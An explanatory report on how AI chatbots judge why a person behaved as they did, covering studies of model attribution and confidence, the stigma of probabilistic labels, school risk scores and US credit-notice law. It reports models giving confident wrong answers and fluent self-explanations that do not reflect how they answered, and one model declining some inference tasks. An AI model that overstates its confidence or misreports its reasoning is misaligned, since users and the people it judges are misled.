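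Grok 4.3 matched the experts most often overall, 58 percent of the time. The 32 models averaged 43 percent on responsibility and 40 percent on blame. Answering "high" to every responsibility question would also have matched the experts about 43 percent of the time. These averages include some very small models. The nine models that the researchers used through companies' online services averaged 54 percent on responsibility and 53 percent on blame. Several of those nine, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, are also small versions, so the largest models may do better.

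The wording of the request made little difference on average. Models matched the experts 40.5 percent of the time when they answered directly and 43.1 percent when they reasoned step by step. The figure was 41.9 percent when they were told to consider five factors from psychological theory, which were whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. It was 40.3 percent when they were told to review their first answer, so a manager who asks a chatbot to think again may not get a better answer.

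Yu and colleagues also studied the internal activity of five small open models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of the five factors in that activity, then altered it to strengthen or weaken one factor and checked whether the verdict changed as the theory predicts. Intention and duty had the most consistent effects. The ability to prevent the outcome, which is the factor that matters most for a worker on a failing connection, had the fewest clear effects, although this doesn't prove that the models ignore it.

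These scenarios are easier than the manager's question in one way, because they supply the relevant facts. The model reads that the soldier knew about the workers, but the manager can't tell the chatbot whether the worker heard the questions. The test also measures agreement with experts about blame, whereas the manager's question has a factual answer that the experts could also get wrong.

### Does the model blame the person or the situation?

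*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) tested whether Llama3, Mistral and Gemma, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, use personal and situational causes unevenly. The models classified tweets from wildfires, floods and earthquakes by the writer's intent, such as seeking or offering help, or by theme, such as damaged infrastructure.

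Salemi and colleagues propose a method in which the model first writes a sentence about the goal of a tweet's author and then receives that sentence as a hint. One tweet addressed anyone whose horses needed shelter from a fire, and gave a link. When Llama3 was told only to think step by step, it classified the author as seeking help. With the hint, it correctly classified the tweet as an offer. When the task is to identify themes, the hint is instead a summary of the tweet, meant to draw attention to the situation.

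The goal hint raised Llama3's F1 score, averaged across the categories, from 80.8 to 88.7 on English tweets from one wildfire and from 82.5 to 86.2 on English tweets from another. The summary hint helped less. It raised the score of Mistral, the best model on themes without hints, from 81.0 to 82.8 on tweets from one flood and from 83.6 to 84.8 on tweets from another. Telling the models to remove bias from their answers had mixed results.

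Salemi and colleagues take the gains as evidence of bias, but the gains could also come from having the model restate the tweet before classifying it. A more direct test supports their interpretation. They asked each model 200 times which kind of cause matters more for judging intent, and all three models underrated personal causes, the opposite of people's correspondence bias. Human evaluators judged 98 percent of a sample of the generated hints faithful to the tweets, but a goal can fit a tweet without being what its author had in mind.

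Larger models may lean the other way. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) examined how models explain people's successes and failures. Smaller models relied on external causes, such as luck and the difficulty of the task, while larger ones favored internal causes, such as effort and ability. The explanations also varied with the person's identity, most clearly between men and women. A manager who describes the same silence twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, might therefore get two different explanations.

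### Which answer did the teenager write?

A model's mistake about a person is easiest to demonstrate when someone has recorded the truth. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three handwritten answers to the extra-credit question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" on a community-college biology exam. The 17-year-old wrote formally that happiness has many interpretations. The 28-year-old listed a roof, a full belly and a car, and the 45-year-old wanted season tickets for ice hockey. In July 2026, Lee ran 1,081 sessions with six models. In most sessions, the model had to match the answers to a list of the writers' ages and genders and state its confidence, while in others it had to estimate the ages without a list.

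| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Estimated the 17-year-old's age correctly without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Three of the models did no better than random matching, which would be right a third of the time, though their average stated confidence ranged from 73 to 88 percent. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 90 percent of trials. Without the list, even Claude was usually wrong, so part of its success came from ruling out the other two writers. A chatbot that chooses well among illness, intoxication and disengagement could also do much worse when it has to think of the causes itself.

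A model's confidence in a particular answer was little help in spotting mistakes. Claude's confidence was slightly higher when it was right. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong, and the other two models showed no clear relationship. If an employer sent only the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, the reviewer could end up checking the more accurate ones.

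True background information could also make the answers worse. When Lee told the models that the texts came from a community-college biology final, Claude's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 percent. Reminding the models that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63 to 84 percent but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

After 603 of the sessions, Lee revealed the writers' ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114, but it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence in the first test. It could not learn from its explanations, because each session started afresh. Still, its fluent account of the mistake did not indicate good judgment. Lee regards such explanations as plausible text rather than a record of how the model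 reached its answer.

The study shows that some widely used models can be confidently wrong about a person most of the time and then explain the error fluently. That is enough to reject the assumption that a chatbot's stated confidence is reliable by default. The study can't show how often models misjudge writers' ages. Lee chose the three texts because the youngest person had written the most formally, and more sessions would only measure the models' responses to those texts more precisely. Lee also didn't test human readers, who might make the same mistake, and no longer has the signed originals.

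### Seeing a cause where there is none

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three language models a test that psychologists use on people. If 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who didn't, the data give no reason to think that the pill works. Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios of this kind, each listing 20 to 100 cases one by one, and asked the models to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

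The correct rating was always 0. Over ten runs of each scenario, GPT-4o mini gave an average rating of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. Gemini answered 0 about 20 percent of the time, Claude about 5 percent and GPT-4o mini never. Invented diseases and treatments got ratings at least as high as real ones, so the models weren't simply relying on medical knowledge.

Carro and colleagues conclude that models reproduce causal language without understanding causes, but they acknowledge that the models may just be avoiding extreme ratings. They also had no human results for a fair comparison and didn't ask the models to reason step by step. All three models date from 2024, and current models can easily compare two recovery rates.

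A manager's question usually doesn't include both rates. If the manager writes only that the worker was ill on Tuesday and missed questions, even a chatbot that is good at arithmetic needs to ask how often the worker misses questions when well.

### Inferring personality from text

A manager might instead ask what kind of person the worker is. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarizes a study by Peters and Matz, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with the people's own questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33. In a later study by Piastra and Catellani, ChatGPT-4 reached correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 on written texts, and its stated confidence poorly predicted its accuracy.

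If the scores and the estimates both follow a bell curve, estimates with a correlation of 0.3 place a person on the correct side of the average about 60 percent of the time, and those with a correlation of 0.4 about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These figures are a historical baseline because the models are several generations old. More recent work uses speech instead of posts. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini and a Llama model, and found that the models struggled to judge one trait when people used no emotional or stress-related language. Lee's results suggest that current models differ widely in what they can infer about a writer.

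Even a perfect personality test wouldn't answer the manager's question, because a conscientious worker can lose interest in a meeting and a careless one can have a bad connection.

### Refusing, hedging and listing alternatives

None of these studies asked a model to explain a named person's absence, slurred speech or silence and checked its answer against the real cause. A direct test could use meetings where a breath test, a doctor or a connection log had established the cause. Researchers would ask each model how probable each possible cause was, including "none of these", then repeat the question with the log included.

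Lee's study gives some evidence on whether models refuse to judge people. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the writers in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. Twelve of these refusals came after Lee mentioned the college exam. GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, never declined, and neither did DeepSeek V4. Refusal therefore seems to depend on how a developer trains its model, and the models that refuse aren't necessarily the most accurate.

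A list of alternatives with percentages can be just as wrong as a single answer, even though it looks more cautious. When Lee asked for a probability for each of the three writers, DeepSeek V4 gave the correct one 25 percent on average, less than the 33 percent that a model with no information should give. Claude ranked the correct writer first 99 percent of the time but gave that writer only 59 percent on average. Both models' lists would look hedged to a reader, although Claude was nearly always right and DeepSeek was usually wrong.

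### What developers' rules cover

Developers' published rules for their models deal more clearly with revealing private facts than with guessing at them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models not to answer requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if the information is online. Its examples include a mayor's personal phone number and employees' home addresses and credit card details. The rule doesn't clearly cover a guess that a worker was drunk, which may be false. Such a guess could harm the worker more than a leaked phone number, and a false statement about a named person can lead to a defamation suit.

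Another rule lets a model summarize, translate or classify sensitive material that the user supplies, but not infer missing parts of material it would otherwise have to withhold. A model could presumably summarize a transcript in which the worker mentions a hangover. It is less clear whether it should classify a transcript by the probable cause of the worker's behavior if the manager asks, because the rule allows classification but the model would be adding a diagnosis that the transcript doesn't contain.

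According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision of the document clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". That seems to apply to a manager who asks why the worker was drunk when nobody has established that they were. The notes describe the document as setting out "intended model behavior", so it isn't evidence of what the models do. For speech, OpenAI's earlier *GPT-4o System Card* listed "ungrounded inference" among the risks the company evaluated. The term means roughly a conclusion about a speaker that the recording can't support.

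Anthropic, which makes Claude, leaves more to the model's judgment. Its *Model training notice* explains that Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude may need to weigh. Anthropic's usage policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, also forbids customers to misuse or solicit private information such as health data without permission. A manager who asks Claude to guess at a worker's illness might break that rule, depending on whether a guess counts as health data.

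A complete ban on guessing about people's health would be simpler to apply, but it could be dangerous in an emergency. Someone who types that a colleague is slurring their words and can't lift one arm needs the chatbot to say immediately that it could be a stroke.

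## What does a probabilistic label do to the person who bears it?

The assistant's note reaches the manager before anyone has asked the worker about the meeting. Even if the manager learns a week later that the microphone was failing, the note may still affect how the manager sees the worker. Psychologists have studied how hints damage people's reputations and how well corrections repair the damage, mostly using newspaper headlines and invented case files.

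### Hints, questions and denials

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues showed people headlines about named individuals and asked what they thought of those people. For example, a headline could be an assertion that a man had links to the Mafia, a question about whether he did, a denial that he did, or a neutral report that he had arrived in town. Readers of the question thought almost as badly of the man as readers of the assertion. Readers of the denial thought less badly of him, but still worse than readers of the neutral headline did.

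If these results apply to the assistant's note, changing "probably intoxicated" to "Could the worker have been drinking?" would do little to protect the worker. Even "no sign of intoxication" might harm the worker if the manager hadn't already thought of alcohol.

People may react this way because they assume that nobody asks such a question without grounds. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that observers therefore treat a leading question as "conjectural evidence" about the person being asked. The answer can mislead observers too, because people try to cooperate with a questioner. If a manager asks "What made you lose interest on Tuesday?", the employee may mention a dull ten minutes, and the manager may take that as an admission of having lost interest. People are especially tempted to assume a question has grounds when it comes from software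 that has analyzed the whole recording.

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen or heard it before. In *"Questioning" the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) tested whether phrasing largely unfamiliar claims as questions would prevent this. In three preregistered experiments, it weakened the effect but did not remove it. Repeating the question of whether the same worker is disengaged in a weekly report could therefore still make the idea seem more plausible each time.

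Hints are also hard to correct. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* found that corrections worked much less well when a news report had only implied a false claim than when it had stated the claim outright, even when the correction came with an alternative explanation. Greater disbelief in the correction didn't explain the difference. Perhaps people hold on more firmly to a conclusion they have drawn themselves.

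An alternative explanation can still repair a reputation better than a denial. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) gave people news dispatches containing innuendo about misconduct by an invented state senator. Contrary evidence did not undo the damage, but another explanation for what had happened worked better. The worker would probably gain more from saying "my microphone kept cutting out" than "I hadn't been drinking", provided they know what the note said and can find out that the microphone was cutting out.

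### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People can keep a belief even after they accept that all the evidence for it was fake. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) describes a 1975 experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from false ones and received invented scores. After the researchers revealed that the scores meant nothing, those given high scores still rated their own ability higher than those given low ones. Observers also kept their first impressions of the participants.

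Anderson and his co-authors tested whether explaining a belief makes it more durable. In their second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and the answers each had given on a test of risk taking. The successful firefighter was the risk taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. Some students then wrote an explanation of the link they had found between risk taking and success. Either link is easy to explain, since a firefighter must sometimes take risks to save people, and a reckless one may get hurt.

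The researchers then told most of the students that both cases were fictitious. Finally, all the students gave their own beliefs about risk taking and success. If they had fully discarded the invented evidence, the two halves would have given similar answers. The table shows how far apart their answers remained.

| Gap between the two halves | Never learned the cases were fictitious | Learned it after writing an explanation | Learned it without writing one |
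|---|---|---|---|
| Expected difference in risky choices between good and bad firefighters (percentage points) | 111 | 74 | 54 |
| Predictions about new trainees (maximum gap 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| The same expected difference on new test questions (percentage points) | 81 | 68 | 36 |

Among students who had written an explanation, the gap was still 67 to 84 percent as large as among students who never learned the truth, compared with 15 to 48 percent for those who hadn't written one. Each group had only ten students for each version of the story. The effect of writing an explanation was not statistically significant on the first measure alone, but it was when the researchers combined all three measures.

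Their first experiment suggested why explanations matter. Students who gave a general principle kept their belief more firmly than students who only restated what the two firefighters had done. The second experiment didn't reliably repeat this result. Other work suggests that explaining something can sway people even when they know it is hypothetical. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which explaining a possible event in someone's life made that event seem more likely. In *Belief perseverance, biased assimilation, and covariation detection*, Anderson and Kellam (1992) used a hypothetical explanation task to shape people's initial beliefs about firefighters.

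The students wrote their own explanations, and reading one written by software, as the manager does, may have less effect. But a manager who forwards the note to the personnel department and adds that the worker has seemed bored since missing out on a promotion has also written an explanation, much as the students did. The promotion will still look like a reason for disengagement after the connection log arrives.

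Anderson and colleagues stress that it can be sensible to keep a belief after losing one piece of evidence for it. A manager who has watched the worker read the news through five other meetings has other reasons to suspect disengagement, whereas the students' only evidence was the examples of two fictitious firefighters.

### Treating 37 percent as certain

People may understand a probability and then ignore it when they decide what to expect next. An honest percentage may therefore not protect the worker, even though a manager who reads "37 percent" knows that the label is more likely wrong than right. *Belief digitization*, by Johnson, Merchant and Keil, reports eight studies in which people learned of two hypotheses that both fitted the information, one more plausible than the other. People acknowledged that the less plausible hypothesis might be true, but made predictions as if it were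 false. The same three researchers reported earlier results from this work in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (2015).

In the running case, the manager may want to know how likely the worker is to miss questions again next week. Say the chance is 40 percent if the worker was disengaged, 20 percent if intoxicated, 10 percent if ill and 5 percent if none of these applied. The manager should weight each figure by the probability of that state:

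0.37 × 40% + 0.07 × 20% + 0.22 × 10% + 0.33 × 5% ≈ 20%

A manager who treats disengagement as the only possible explanation will expect 40 percent, twice the correct figure. Better calibration wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the 37 percent was already correct.

### Sympathy or anger

The psychologist Bernard Weiner's influential account of how people react to the causes of success and failure classifies those causes by locus (whether the cause lies in the person or the situation), stability (whether it is likely to last) and controllability (whether the person could have done something about it). Stability affects what observers expect next time, and controllability affects their feelings, so they tend to be angry about a failure the person could have prevented and sympathetic about one the person couldn't.

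| Possible cause | Locus | Stability | Could the worker have prevented it? | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Worker | Temporary | Usually not | Sympathy |
| Chronic illness | Worker | Lasting | Usually not | Sympathy, with lower expectations |
| Drinking before the meeting | Worker | Temporary, unless the manager infers a habit | Yes, in most managers' eyes | Anger |
| Disengagement | Worker | Either | Yes, in most managers' eyes | Irritation, perhaps with lower expectations |
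| Bad connection | Situation | Usually temporary | Often not | Little change in opinion of the worker |

In 1969 Irving Piliavin, Judith Rodin and Jane Piliavin reported a field experiment on reactions to illness and drunkenness, in which a man collapsed on New York subway trains. Passengers helped him without prompting in 62 of 65 trials when he carried a cane, but in 19 of 38 when he smelled of liquor and carried a bottle in a paper bag. They may have kept away from the drunk man because they were afraid of him, so the experiment doesn't establish that anger made the difference. Weiner later asked students to imagine similar scenes, and they reported less sympathy and more anger and disgust for the drunk man than for the man with the cane.

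A medical label can reduce blame and still harm the person who bears it. *Beyond case vignettes* showed psychology undergraduates in Germany specific behaviors with and without a diagnostic label. Students found the labeled behaviors less blameworthy, as Weiner's account predicts. They also found them less common, less typical of their own behavior and a stronger sign that the person depends on outside help, though no less acceptable, normal or treatable. A manager who thinks the worker is ill may be understanding about the meeting but still give an important client to someone else.

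These differences mean that two labels with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Imagine 100 notes that blame illness and 100 that blame intoxication, with 30 false notes in each group. A false illness note that leads to a sympathetic email and an unnecessary day off might cause the worker one hour of trouble. If a false intoxication note leads to a disciplinary hearing and sometimes to dismissal, the average might be 40 hours. The false illness notes would then cause 30 hours of trouble in total, compared with 1,200 for the false intoxication notes. Both sets of errors would count equally in the Brier score if the system had given them the same probabilities.

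The opposite mistake can endanger other people. A note that attributes a drunk worker's slurring to illness spares the worker an accusation, but the worker might drive a forklift that afternoon.

### Young people at risk of psychosis

Psychiatry offers the closest studied example of an explicitly probabilistic label. Clinicians identify some teenagers and young adults as at high risk of psychosis because they have mild or brief forms of its symptoms, such as an unfounded worry about being watched. About 30 to 35 percent develop psychosis within two and a half years. The rest carry a label that refers to a condition they may never develop.

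*Public Stigma Associated With Psychosis Risk Syndrome in a College Population*, an experiment by Lawrence Yang and colleagues, tested how other people react to the label. In 2010 the researchers gave 153 students at an urban college a description of an 18-year-old who had withdrawn from friends and sometimes thought they heard their name in the wind. The versions differed only in the character's sex and the psychiatrist's diagnosis, which was depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, or a high risk of psychosis. Some students in the high-risk group also read that only 35 percent of such people develop psychosis. Reactions to depression and anxiety were similar, so the researchers combined them.

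| Students' reactions | Depression or anxiety | Schizophrenia | High risk of psychosis | High risk, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to have the person as a neighbor or close friend (0 to 2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unwilling to help (higher is less willing) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Thought violence toward others likely | 41% | 63% | 55% | 36% |
| Thought self-harm likely | 78% | 81% | 79% | 54% |

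Compared with depression or anxiety, the high-risk label increased students' wish for distance by about 0.55 standard deviations and their unwillingness to help by about 0.64. Both are medium-sized effects by psychologists' usual standards. The explanation reduced the wish for distance by about 0.6 standard deviations and also reduced the share of students who thought self-harm likely.

That result is encouraging for attaching probabilities to labels, but it seems to conflict with the finding that people ignore the less likely hypothesis. The two may be compatible, since psychosis within two and a half years was the less likely outcome, at 35 percent. Students were also told that the person had not yet developed a full psychotic disorder, which might have reassured them even without a number.

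There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Only about 30 people read each version, except in the combined depression and anxiety group. Six of the 28 comparisons between labels were statistically significant, and one or two would be expected by chance alone. The high-risk label produced a stronger wish for distance than the schizophrenia label, though that difference was not significant. On one measure, nearly all the students said they wouldn't let a child of theirs date or marry the person, whatever the diagnosis, so the described symptoms had already put them off.

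A 2018 experiment with 96 undergraduates did not find the same effect. It also held the symptoms constant and used five versions: schizophrenia, clinical high risk, another technical name for the risk state, "a bad breakup", and no label. Overall stigma didn't differ among them. The only difference was that students held the person with the breakup more responsible than the person with schizophrenia, as Weiner's account would suggest. With about 19 students per version, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.55 standard deviations between two labels. The result weakens the case that risk labels stigmatize but can't rule out that they do.

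### What the people themselves report

Young people who receive the label often find their symptoms harder to live with than the label. Yang, Link and colleagues (2015), in *Stigma related to labels and symptoms in individuals at clinical high-risk*, surveyed 38 people who had entered a specialized clinic nearly a year earlier, on average. Respondents reported more shame and discrimination because of their symptoms than because of attending the clinic. Attending also brought more positive feelings, such as hope, than the symptoms did. But the label was not harmless, since people who felt more ashamed of attending were also more anxious, even after the researchers accounted for their symptoms.

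*Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth* (Yang, Grivel and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, separated the two sources of stigma more carefully. It analyzed answers from 113 people who knew or believed they were at risk, most of whom had been identified less than a month before.

| Type of stigma | From the label | From symptoms | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
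| Shame (3 to 12) | 6.3 | 7.0 | 0.35, symptoms higher |
| Secrecy (0 to 5) | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.52, label higher |
| Discrimination (5 to 25) | 9.7 | 10.0 | Not significant |

The last column shows the average difference between each person's two answers, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Symptoms caused somewhat more shame, but people worked harder to hide the label. Of the nine significant links between stigma and self-esteem, social support or quality of life, eight involved stigma from symptoms. The ninth was between discrimination over the label and lower self-esteem. All the answers date from one point in time, so people with low self-esteem may simply have noticed more discrimination.

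Other labels may matter more to these young people than the risk label. In *Impact of "Psychosis Risk" Identification*, Yang, Woodberry and colleagues (2019) asked 148 of them which condition had most affected how they thought of themselves. Of these, 67.6 percent named depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, and 27.7 percent named psychosis or schizophrenia. Many had lived with a diagnosis of depression or anxiety before anyone mentioned psychosis. Only 45 of the 148 had received formal feedback from the clinic about their risk, so the survey probably understates the label's effect after a clinician delivers it.

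The label mattered more to people who did know. The odds that the label had the greatest effect on their self-image were 4.0 times as high among those who recalled someone telling them about the risk, and 8.8 times as high among those who thought they were at risk. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 1.1 to 15.0 and 2.0 to 39.1.

### From the clinic to the employer

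The finding that symptoms stigmatize more than labels applies best to colleagues who were in the meeting. They heard the slurred speech, and a note about its cause may add little to their opinion. Someone in personnel who reads the note six months later knows only the label. If the laptop garbled the audio and the worker had no symptoms, any stigma from being thought ill comes only from the software's label and the people who believed it.

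The worker also can't expect the relief that some patients felt. In Columbia University's *Identifying Youth as "At Risk" for Mental Problems May Be Less Stigmatizing*, Yang mentions relief and understanding among the benefits of being identified. Those patients had sought help. Clinicians examined them, explained that most people at risk don't develop psychosis, and referred them for treatment if they weren't already receiving it. An assistant that sends a guess to a manager offers the worker no examination or treatment, and may not even tell them about the guess.

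The patients could also decide whom to tell, and many told few people. The worker loses that choice if the employer hears first. A worker who never learns of the note can't feel ashamed of it, but may notice shorter replies from the manager and fewer interesting assignments without knowing why.

The vignette experiments are closer to the manager's position because they measured how people reacted to reading about someone else. But the students were judging a stranger, and nothing depended on their answers. A manager knows the worker, which could soften the label's effect, and controls the worker's pay, which makes any remaining effect more serious. The students also thought a psychiatrist had made the diagnosis. Some managers will trust software less than a psychiatrist, while others may think it more objective.

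### Red, yellow and green students in Wisconsin

Schools have used algorithmic risk labels long enough for researchers to measure what happened to the students. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), an article by students, explains that schools received lists marking each student green for low risk of dropping out, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk.

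*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked students well. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of high-risk students and about 90 percent of all students in the state. A high-risk student was therefore about three times as likely as the average student not to graduate on time. But a teacher who took the red high-risk label to mean "will drop out" would have been wrong about at least seven in ten of the students who had it.

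The Markup reports that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, which must refer to its warnings rather than to all its predictions. It also reports that the system was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students, while Perdomo and colleagues found its predictions more accurate for non-White students. These findings could both be right if they refer to different kinds of error. In 2019–20, about 25 percent of Black students and 6 percent of White students in Wisconsin did not graduate on time. If warnings were correct equally often for both groups, and the system identified the same share of each group's students who would not graduate on time, Chouldechova's formula implies that Black students who graduated on time would have received false warnings about five times as often as White students who did.

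Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect on graduation by comparing students just above and just below the cutoffs between risk categories. These students are very similar, but schools see one group as higher risk, so a difference in their later graduation rates can be attributed to the category and to whatever schools did about it. Being in the higher-risk category raised the chance of on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12 percent, so the label may have helped quite a lot, had no effect, or done slight harm.

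Randomized trials of similar systems are only a little more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, where chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that students in the same trial also failed fewer courses. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

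None of these figures measures whether teachers thought less of the students in red. Some teachers could have given up on a student while others arranged tutoring, and the graduation estimate would combine both effects. Researchers also cannot easily trace how schools responded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

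In The Markup, students who had founded their school's first Black Student Union after experiencing racist incidents explain why labels from an algorithm hurt. They learned about the system only when a reporter contacted them. Their account can't show how common that reaction was, but it shows that a student can feel the harm of a label years after the school received it, regardless of the label's effect on graduation rates.

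Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need a label for each student. They calculate that the state could have raised graduation rates at least as much by using facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, to direct help. Within a school, test scores and other individual facts added little to the prediction. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn that these findings may not hold in places with very different geography, such as New York City.

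An employer could try the same approach with missed questions. If most of them come from one office, it makes sense to check that office's network before asking which workers there have lost interest.

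## What reasons does credit-scoring law require?

A worker may never find out that the assistant's note exists, but people refused credit in the United States have had a legal right to the reasons since 1977. Lenders often base these refusals on a statistical score. Lending has probably spent longer than any other field explaining statistical judgments to the people judged, so credit law is a natural place to look for rules about the note.

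### A refusal under US law

Suppose a bank refuses Dana a car loan because her credit score is too low. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first prohibited lenders only from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, age and other grounds, and gave applicants a right to reasons whenever a creditor takes "adverse action" against them (U.S. Code, § 1691). Adverse action means refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing credit arrangement, or refusing to lend roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. A creditor is anyone who regularly grants or arranges credit, so the bank owes Dana an explanation even if another company calculated her score.

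The statement of reasons is called an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, administers the detailed rules in Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the bank 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify Dana in writing. The bank must either give its reasons or tell her she can have them if she asks within 60 days. A lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its reasons orally.

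The reasons must be specific, so the bank can't just write that Dana fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach the passing score. Nor can it give "incomplete application" as the reason if she left a question blank but the bank had enough information to decide. The reasons must also be the principal ones. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons and says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but the bank may not leave out any principal reason.

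Each reason must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If Dana's score depended on the age of her car, the bank must tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. If she passed the scoring stage but a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

The bank does not have to explain to Dana how or why a factor counted against her. For example, under the commentary, a notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Dana might learn that her length of residence mattered, but not how much another year at the same address would have helped.

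The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which the bureau has since withdrawn, argued that specific reasons are even more important when an algorithm uses unexpected data. If an algorithm denied someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited people's credit partly because they used pawn shops and night clubs.

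Cutting someone's credit for going to night clubs comes close to judging their character. But even under the circular, the lender would have had to disclose only the visits, not what it thought they showed about the customer.

### Explaining a decision, a score or a person

A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers reports that specialized agencies compile about people's finances, reputation or way of life. Under § 1681m of the U.S. Code, employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who acts against a person because of such a report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the person about their right to get a free copy and dispute errors. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose the score and its key factors. Section 1681g defines key factors as everything that lowered that person's score, listed in order of effect, and normally limits the list to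 four.

Disclosing the key factors in a credit score doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not the bank's decision. Suppose Dana's score is low mainly because of late payments, but the bank refuses her a loan because her income is too small for the monthly installments. Late payments are a key factor in her score, but disclosing that wouldn't tell her why the bank refused the loan.

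| Question | Who has to answer it | Answer in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse the loan? | The bank, under ECOA | Her income is too small for the loan |
| Why is her credit score low? | The bank, under the FCRA, if it used the score | Late payments |
| Why did she pay late? | Nobody | She was in the hospital for six weeks |

Credit law does not require anyone to explain why Dana paid late. The notice would be the same whether she was ill, forgot, or preferred to spend the money on a vacation. The bank does not need to know the reason, since its score only has to predict repayment.

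The assistant's note does offer an explanation for what the worker did. The closest equivalent of "late payments" in the meeting would be "two unanswered questions". A notice that followed the credit rules would list what the assistant recorded and leave out "illness", "intoxication" and "disengagement", unless one of these was itself a factor in a later decision.

Credit law avoids false explanations of people's behavior partly by letting lenders ignore the actual reasons for it. A borrower who paid late during an illness and has recovered may be a better risk than one who is always careless, but both get the same score if the rest of their records match.

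### How a scorecard produces reasons

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. In an invented example, the bank requires 160 points and Dana has 95. To choose its reason codes, the bank compares her points on each factor with other people's:

gap = average points in the comparison group − Dana's points

The factors with the largest gaps become the reasons. The commentary accepts two comparison groups: applicants who only just passed, and all applicants.

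| Factor | Dana's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 25 | 55 | 30 | 60 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 35 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 32 | −8 | 35 | −5 |
| Total | 95 | 162 | 67 | 195 | 100 |

If the bank gives Dana two reasons, they will depend on whom it compares her with. Compared with people who barely passed, the reasons will be her credit use and length of residence. Compared with all applicants, they will be her late payments and credit use. The first list omits late payments because many people who barely pass have also paid late, so late payments distinguish her less from that group. The bank may use either method.

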